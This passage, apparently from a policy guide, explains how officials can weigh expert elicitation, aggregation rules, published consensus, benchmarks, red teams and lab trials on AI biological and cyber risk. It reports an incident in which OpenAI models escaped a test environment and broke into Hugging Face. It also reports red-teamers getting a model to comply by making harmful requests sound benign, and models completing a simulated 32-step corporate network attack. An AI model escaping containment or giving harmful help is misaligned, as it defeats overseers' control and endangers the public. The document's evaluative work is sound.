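In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Two virologists might both estimate that between 10% and 40% of graduates would succeed in the laboratory, but one might be 60% confident in that range and the other 95%. The range alone would hide this difference. Having to name the extremes also makes people less overconfident. Murray and colleagues prepare their experts with short calibration exercises, past incident reports and base rates (how often similar events have happened).

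During the discussion, experts can correct misunderstandings and learn facts they lacked. The Delphi panel held its discussion in writing. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, panellists could read one colleague's prediction that by 2030 models would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours, enough to sustain an attack on infrastructure, and also the claim that AI systems have no goals at all. In Murray and colleagues' project, superforecasters question the experts' reasoning, which helps experts who are not used to probabilities.

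Answers can move closer together after a discussion without improving. Panellists may have learned something, or they may just have followed the majority. The Delphi survey also filled in people's previous answers, which saved time but made someone who reconsidered and kept their answer look the same as someone who clicked through. An official should therefore ask for the first and last answers, with the reasons for any large changes. If several experts raised their estimates after hearing that a model had solved a particular laboratory problem, the official can ask for evidence that it did.

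Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds, panellists still differed sharply on how likely catastrophic harm was, though the study did not test those answers for consensus. The panel agreed more on who is vulnerable. For these ratings, consensus required at least 90% to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority to be exactly on it. (The paper gives this majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases it rated "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those it rated "moderately vulnerable".

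Experts who review someone else's numbers may approve them without much scrutiny. To check for this, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test is clever and easy to run, but they tried it on only one person.

### Giving more weight to better-calibrated experts

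Both projects gave every expert the same weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have one true answer in the bottom interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the top.

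Cooke measures the distance between the expected and actual results with the statistic

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the share of true answers that should fall in interval $i$, and $s_i$ is the share that did. If the expert is well calibrated, this roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

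| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the expert's 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The expert in the last row was overconfident, since half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The score drops so steeply that the expert in the second row would get more than 4,000 times as much weight as this one, other things being equal. Organisers usually set a cut-off score and ignore everyone below it.

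Scoring calibration alone would reward experts for giving vague answers. An expert whose ranges were so wide that no answer fell outside them would still score 0.24 if the true answers were split evenly around their middle values (0, 10, 10, 0), ahead of the expert in the third row. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ by a factor of a few at most, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so in practice the information score mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

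The weights partly reflect luck, because 20 questions is a small sample. A well-calibrated expert has about a one in ten chance of getting a score as bad as the one in the third row. The test questions must also resemble the real ones. For AI and biology, organisers could use unpublished results from laboratory trials, or a new model's benchmark scores before its release. An expert who does well on those has shown some skill at judging what models and beginners can do. No such test exists for estimates of how often terrorists would try to start an epidemic.

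Good test questions are worth using where they exist, at least to identify experts whose ranges are much too narrow. If organisers can find only questions about unrelated subjects, giving every expert equal weight is probably safer.

### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a model will lead to a catastrophe, and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 2.3%, while the median, the middle answer, is 0.3%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The organisers turn each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability, which is 0.32%.

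If the official's limit is 1%, the model fails under the mean and passes under both of the other rules, although the experts said the same things. The rules also respond differently when a single expert changes their mind:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.32% |
| Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.13% |

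The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. This is reasonable if each expert is equally likely to be right, since a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10% adds two percentage points to the combined estimate. The geometric mean gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight in either direction, which suits estimates that range over several orders of magnitude, but a single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero. One careless expert can do little to distort the median, but for the same reason, a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed has little effect on it.

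The mean is the most defensible rule for a decision about catastrophic harm, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The official should then check why that expert is worried, since most of the result depends on that expert's answer. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish the individual answers so that others can try a different rule.

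The 21% figure from the Delphi study is a mean too. A panel would have nearly the same mean if a fifth of its members answered 80% and the rest 7%, and most of that panel would think a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues are also describing the panel's averages when they write that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The 95% confidence interval around the 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't measure whether such experts are right. The data are public, so an official can check how much the individual answers varied.

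Combining answers takes more care when the experts have estimated several steps of an attack. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each 90%. The first expert's overall chance is 1% and the second's is 81%, which average to 41%. Averaging each step first would give 50% twice, and an overall chance of 25%. Murray and colleagues avoid this distortion by keeping each expert's answers together. Their computer simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's ranges, calculates the total harm and repeats this many times. The results still reflect the experts' disagreement, but Murray and colleagues warn that they probably understate the risk of extremely large losses.

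### Experts who share their sources

An average of many answers is more accurate than a single answer only if the experts' errors at least partly cancel out. Experts who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as that of

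$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent experts. With 46 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this effective number is about 3.2. A panel of 272 would raise it only to 3.3, and no panel could get beyond $1/r$, which is 3.33. With a correlation of 0.1, the 46 experts would be worth 8.4 independent ones.

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of experts on AI and biology are, because measuring this would require many past estimates with known answers. The correlation is probably substantial, because the field is small and panels often recruit by asking members to recommend colleagues. Experts also draw on shared information when organisers give them all the same briefing and when they discuss the questions between rounds. Both practices may still be worthwhile because they can make each expert more accurate, but they make agreement among the final answers weaker evidence than it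 appears.

The same problem limits a cheaper method that Murray and colleagues tried, in which a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups in their trend and reasoning. They also changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers swapped one benchmark for another that measured similar skills. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Five experts simulated by one model probably share most of their errors, and if those errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

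An official with a limited budget should therefore look for experts who learned about the subject in different ways, rather than for more experts. Suppose the 46 experts were two groups of 23, such as laboratory scientists who train beginners and evaluators who have watched people use the model. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, the effective number would rise from 3.2 to about 6.

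## Reading a published consensus

A published consensus spares an official the work of assembling a panel, because its authors have already chosen the experts, read the studies and argued over the wording. But experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth, so the official needs to know how they came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, implies that if 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Having more experts improves the majority's accuracy much less when they copy each other or rely on the same sources.

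Scientists who write a consensus statement read each other's papers and argue, so their judgments are not independent. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), points out that this can help, because critical discussion can improve a conclusion and a large group can divide up work that no member could do alone. He therefore asks what best explains the agreement. An outsider can rely on it if the best explanation is that the experts know something, but not if a shared bias, a common interest or luck explains it just as well.

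Miller sets three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. One is that the experts share standards, so that they mean the same things by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. According to an analysis Miller cites, delegates at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo were able to agree on a text about "family planning" and "reproductive rights" partly because each country could interpret those terms in its own way.

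The evidence must also converge, meaning that different methods point to the same conclusion and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. Finally, the group must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a reader who sees several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, then learns that tobacco companies helped fund every one. The evidence still seems to converge, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

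Even a large and varied group can be wrong together. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. These separate pressures all favored the acid theory. In 1984 the scientist Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory.

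Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of radiation, written by leading geneticists who disagreed strongly about safe doses. They hid their disagreement because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Some visible disagreement is therefore reassuring, and a consensus does not need to be unanimous. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is only about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

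A claim can be true, and the experts may have good reasons for it, even if the consensus behind it fails these conditions. But their agreement then adds nothing to those reasons, so an official who cannot judge the reasons has very little basis for judging the claim.

### Finding out what a field thinks

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can identify a scientific consensus, using climate change as her example. She ranks people by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the researchers whose findings the field relies on. She then distrusts those who have conflicts of interest or a record of misleading statements, avoid peer review, withhold data without good reason, or keep repeating a claim without answering objections.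 She argues that a layperson should suspend judgement until the vast majority of a diverse group of trustworthy experts agree, then accept their view even if a handful dissent.

Anderson recommends using surveys, literature reviews and reports from bodies like the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether experts agree. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published a well-known review of this kind in 2004. She read 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found that three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were warming the planet, none disagreed, and the rest took no position.

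In a later book, *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes argues for relying on consensus even though individual scientists make mistakes and no single method guarantees the truth. Scientific communities test their members' claims by criticising them, and this works better when the members have different outlooks. She concludes that a consensus deserves trust if it has survived such criticism. Her argument therefore gives little support to a claim that everyone in a field repeats but few have tried to refute.

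In *The Consensus Rule*, Edward Cheng applies the same idea to courts. He would ask a jury whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. An official could ask whether virologists believe that a model would help a biology graduate make influenza virus. This question is much easier for a layperson, but it has an answer only if virologists have a settled view.

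Anderson's checks are harder to apply to AI than to climate science. She ranks experts partly by peer-reviewed publications and citations, which take years to accumulate, and AI companies publish much of the evidence about their own models. An official who ignored everyone with ties to a developer would lose many of the people who know the models best. The official would do better to keep those people's evidence and check whether anyone without such ties has found the same thing.

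### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is probably the closest thing to a published consensus on AI's dangers. Governments started the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes.

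Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated representatives to an advisory panel. The United States is not among them, although many of the writers work at American institutions. The advisers comment on drafts, as do civil-society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers then decide which comments to accept.

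According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government that supported the work. This is consistent with Miller's account of consensus, in which people agree to let a claim stand as the group's position but need not all believe it personally. An official can therefore cite the text as the position of the writing team, but not as the belief of 29 governments or of the 100 or so experts involved. In the introduction, the writers attribute only one shared belief to all the contributors, that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

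Bengio and colleagues often use the phrase "some experts" to report disagreement. On biological weapons, some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures. Others argue that AI makes developing a weapon somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts hold each view, so readers cannot tell whether either is common. The two views are compatible, because a model could make the work somewhat easier and still leave it very hard.

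The writers are firmer about test results and documented events. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The writers call the evidence on real-world uplift "mixed". One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks meant to represent the steps of acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, possibly used unrepresentative participants and soon went out of date.

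On hacking, the writers report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. So far, AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. The writers cannot tell whether it will help attackers more than defenders, or how much it has contributed to the rise in attacks, part of which may reflect better detection.

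According to the sentence about safeguards, several companies agreed that they could not rule out a danger, which is different from agreeing that the danger exists.

### Applying Miller's conditions

The safety report does best on social diversity. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to arrive. Its reviewers come from several continents and from industry and civil society. But the contributor list gives employers but not disciplines, so a reader cannot tell how many virologists took part.

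Some contributors to the safety report also produced other work that an official might consult. Malcolm Murray, who led the project that used the IDEA protocol to estimate cyber risk, led a chapter of the report. Luca Righetti, who estimated the risk of bioterrorism, was an informal reviewer. Agreement between their work and the report is therefore weaker evidence than if they had not been involved in it.

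The report does less well on shared standards, because the developers that added safeguards were applying different rules. OpenAI treated its model as having "High" capability as a precaution. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3, which is based partly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. Google DeepMind responded to an early warning that its model might be approaching a threshold. Each decision was reasonable, but together they do not show that the companies agreed on one claim.

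The evidence converges on some claims but not others. Benchmarks, competitions and incident reports all suggest that AI has become better at hacking. In biology, models do very well on written tests, but studies of what people achieve with them have produced conflicting results. By Miller's conditions, an official has good reason to accept that AI systems have gained a lot of relevant knowledge. There is no consensus on whether a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

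Much of the biological evidence also comes from AI companies. Anthropic tested its own models in the study that found substantial uplift, and the writers' graph comparing models with experts uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Miller's tobacco example is a reason for caution here, although the bias is less obvious. Tobacco companies profit when studies find smoking safe, whereas an AI company that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards but may also gain a reputation for having a powerful model.

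Some of the most relevant evidence was unavailable to the writers. In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) proposes that experts who meet to combine evidence should consider all that is available and reach some agreement in assessing it. For biological weapons, governments classify much of the data, and treaties and security laws discourage realistic experiments. Researchers often do harmless substitute experiments instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. An official with a security clearance may therefore know things that the writers did not.

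### The United Nations panel

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has so far published only a preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. Their work covers seven areas, including health, education, the economy and human rights, so dangerous capabilities are only a small part of it.

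The panel is not a fully independent check on the safety report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists at least two other members who are senior advisers to the safety report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir.

Readers can also easily mistake a comment about the panel's work for one of its findings. In the press release, Bengio, one of the co-chairs, says that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement should be attributed to all 40 members only if it also appears in the report they produced.

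### How a consensus goes out of date

In March 2025 the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a consensus report on AI and biosecurity. Its committee looked at what existing biological AI tools could do and what data was available to train them. It concluded that the tools could help design simpler things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus, and that nobody had the data to train a tool that could.

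Six months later, in September 2025, researchers announced that an AI model trained on genetic data had designed working viruses. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first time generative AI had designed a whole genome. They add that the result was a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

After the new result, an official can no longer cite the report for the claim that AI cannot design viruses, though the result doesn't show that the committee misread its evidence. The claim may still hold for viruses that infect humans, but the official would need newer evidence to say so. The committee also recommended watching for particular datasets and capabilities that would change the risk, and that advice is still useful.

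Statements that something does not exist or cannot yet be done tend to go out of date first. Before relying on an older consensus, an official can note everything it lists as missing and search for news of each item.

The safety report has the same problem. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so by November 2026 even its newest sources were about a year old. It mentions an uplift study, partly funded by an industry group, that had not yet reported results. It came too early to include the results of the 153-person laboratory trial or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An official who relied only on the safety report would miss evidence that lowers concern about biology and evidence that raises concern about hacking.

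### Letters, joint papers and silence

An open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is not a consensus, however many people sign it, because the number of signatures doesn't show how many people read the letter and chose not to sign. If 1,000 researchers in a field of 100,000 sign, the other 99,000 may disagree with the letter, dislike the wording or never have seen it. A survey is more informative because its organisers can report how many people they asked and how many refused.

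Signatories may also have different reasons for signing. Letters usually ask for action, and two people can support the same action while disagreeing about the facts. One might want slower AI development because of biological weapons and the other because of unemployment. A few well-qualified signatures are still enough to disprove the claim that no serious expert is worried. The official should check how many signatories work in the field where the harm would occur.

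A joint paper commits its authors to more than a letter does, but it represents only their views. On 28 September 2026, a group of researchers published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Gioino reports that the lead author was Alan Chan of GovAI and that the co-authors included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Notably, senior people at rival companies put their names to the same text. But people who thought the warning was mistaken had no reason to join, so the list of authors cannot show how common the view is.

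People who write a paper together may disagree on related matters. At a briefing the next day, Chan said that outsiders cannot completely trust AI companies to tell them about the safety of their models. Pachocki and Clark help run two of those companies, and co-authoring the paper with Chan does not show that they share his opinion.

Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement. Oreskes counted abstracts that took no position separately from those that accepted human-caused warming, and an official should likewise count quiet experts separately from those who agree. A virologist who has never objected to a claim about AI may have signed a confidentiality agreement, may worry that explaining an objection would help an attacker, or may have no opinion. One specialist told 80,000 Hours that many people in biosecurity were not really thinking about AI.

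### When there is no consensus

80,000 Hours concluded from its interviews that biosecurity experts had no consensus about how AI would affect their field. They disagreed in part because the question was broad. The expert who saw no threat in ChatGPT was worried about AI tools for biological design, and wanted the US government to fund new defences against them immediately. If an official asked whether AI was dangerous in biology, this expert could truthfully answer yes or no. Another expert thought that designing novel pathogens might become feasible within months or years, when people had expected it to take decades. The AI-designed bacterial viruses lend that view some support.

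Some experts may know the answer even when there is no consensus, since, as Miller notes, misunderstandings or personal rivalries can keep them from agreeing. But a layperson cannot easily tell which experts know. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement is reasonable for a citizen, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do about a model due for release.

The official should record that the experts disagree and give the range of their views. A midpoint between "no threat" and "incredibly skilled at creating bioweapons" might be a position no expert holds. An official who picks one expert's view should attribute it to that expert rather than to the field as a whole.

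Experts who disagree about a danger sometimes agree about what to do. One interviewee saw an urgent need for action on AI, another dismissed fears about language models as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", and a third thought AI might accelerate biological risks. All three wanted stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders to make dangerous pathogens harder to obtain. Three people are not a representative sample, but because they supported screening despite their different views, an official can back it without first deciding which of them is right about AI.

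## Testing the system: benchmarks, red teams and trials

When experts disagree, an official can turn to tests of the model itself, which vary widely in cost and realism. Benchmarks are the cheapest in the long run because a developer can rerun the same questions on every new model. In a simulated operation, a model or a team of testers attempts something closer to a real attack. Trials measure what people manage to do with a model's help, which is closest to what an official wants to know, but they are so slow and expensive that very few exist.

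### A benchmark written by virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in April 2025, measures how well a model can help when an experiment goes wrong. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what caused it or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

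SecureBio set a baseline by giving virologists questions only from the areas they considered their specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The expert score of 22.1% is better than it looks because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a candidate gets credit only for picking every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. They will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, because $0.74^5 \approx 0.22$. Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will score about 44%. So although o3 scored twice as high as the experts, it may have been right about individual statements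 only around 11 percentage points more often.

The virologists also had to work without colleagues, whom they would ask in a real laboratory if they were stuck. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same test, reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult any other source except AI models. The correct answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have learned from the writings of the whole field, which makes them good at working out what its experts would agree on. The result therefore does not show that o3 surpassed the profession's collective knowledge.

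### Why a low score settled more than a high one

Until recently, companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger because models did worse on them than experts, writes an organiser of a large laboratory trial in an essay for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Laboratory work often goes wrong, so a beginner's assistant has to be able to work out why. A model that can't do this in a written test probably can't do it for a beginner. Even if the model can, the beginner still has to describe the problem accurately, notice when the advice is wrong, get materials and do the work by hand.

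Even a model with a low score on the virology test might have helped novices a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, so a model that scored 15% would have done three times as well as them, though worse than the experts. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) criticises companies for setting thresholds above expert level. Under such a threshold, a real virologist, who has the skills to cause serious harm, might not count as a concern.

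A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer. When SecureBio ran a related test about dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions. On the few it answered, it outscored OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5. Officials therefore need to know the refusal rate to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

AI Frontiers concluded from the high scores that public AI models increase the risk of biological weapons by orders of magnitude, because they make the skills of a few hundred top virologists available to hundreds of millions of people. The risk would rise that much if the number of capable people did, but the argument assumes that anyone with access to a model also has its skill. A benchmark can't show this, because it tests the model without a person using it.

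### The latest scores

In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the test's 322 questions, and SecureBio found that it did better than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so.

A revised version of the test, with 279 questions, came out in July 2026. The AI company Reflection used the 107 questions without images to compare its new model, Beam, with 12 others. All 13 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. Beam's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's because GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions. On the test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored at least 48%, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts.

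A test that every leading model passes can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but it can still show whether a new model stands out from earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only tests whose results are easy to compare between companies and over time. Readers can also usually look at sample questions to see what a score means. SecureBio now publishes its scores for nine companies' models, going back more than three years, so an official can check a developer's claim that its new model is not unusual.

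### Red teams and simulated attacks

A red team is a group of people who try to get harmful help from a model, as an attacker might. Three SecureBio biologists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The model usually discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical details, but it sometimes complied when the biologists made a request sound harmless. They thought the lack of practical detail would limit how much the model helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research direction.

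The biologists also noticed behavior that a benchmark would miss. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study that was not yet published. On some computer-based tasks, its response included a refusal followed by a partly correct answer, so a count of refusals alone would have overstated how often it withheld help.

A red team's failure to get dangerous help is weaker evidence than a success. SecureBio's biologists did not systematically try to defeat the model's safeguards, and they were unsure whether a highly motivated user could. An attacker might also have months to try.

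In computer intrusion, testers can let the model carry out the whole operation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has built a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two.

With 32 steps, small differences in skill have large effects on how often a model completes the attack. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and a single failure ends the attempt. To finish 20% of the time, it would need to succeed at 95.1% of steps, since $0.951^{32} \approx 0.20$. To finish 60% of the time, it would need 98.4%. (Real models can often retry a failed step, so they don't have to be this reliable.) If a developer reports that its model has never completed the attack, an official should therefore ask how many steps it got through.

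Ten attempts each are also too few to rank the models. If two equally able models had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split those successes six to two or more unevenly about 17% of the time. Both models can clearly finish the attack, but the results are only weak evidence that Claude Mythos Preview is better at it. An official should also ask whether anyone was defending the simulated network, because real companies try to detect intruders and shut them out.

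This kind of test suits hacking because the model can do the work itself. In biology, a person usually has to do much of the work by hand, so testers need to watch people work in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The 153-person trial was the largest public one of its kind and took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, estimated the risk of bioterrorism for GovAI.

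The participants were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose from the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

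For eight weeks the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks to complete but no instructions or technical help from staff. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project.

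Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, and the organisers had registered this comparison as their main result before they started. If AI made no difference, at least four of the nine people who finished would be in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance (P = 0.759). The main result therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but the 76% is not the probability that AI is useless.

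With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group.

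The trial is more informative about how often beginners succeed at all. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI is about 2% to 13%, far below the 40.4% in the plan. Few beginners could do all of the core work in eight weeks, even with AI.

AI looks more helpful in the results for individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, and 21 of the stages were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also passed the earlier ones.

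Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range. They estimated the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The 1.42 estimate applies to a single task, not to the whole sequence.

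Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who used AI came to think it helped them less, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense for skills such as handling cells, which are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

By November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because models will improve and people will get better at using them.

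### Novices with the same models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested novices at a computer. The novices were given difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some with AI models and the internet and some with the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the Active Site trial, so better models do not explain the difference.

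| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer-based study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 for the questions, 47 for the programming tasks |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Measure of success | Finishing three laboratory tasks | Getting the right answer |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

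Zhang and colleagues write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its level without AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts.

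The gap between the studies is probably mainly because the computer-based study required only correct answers, so a participant could get full credit by copying the model's answer. Many would have scored higher if they had copied more often, because the best models alone usually outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, people had to use the advice to produce working cells and DNA, and one bad recommendation could delay every step that depended on it.

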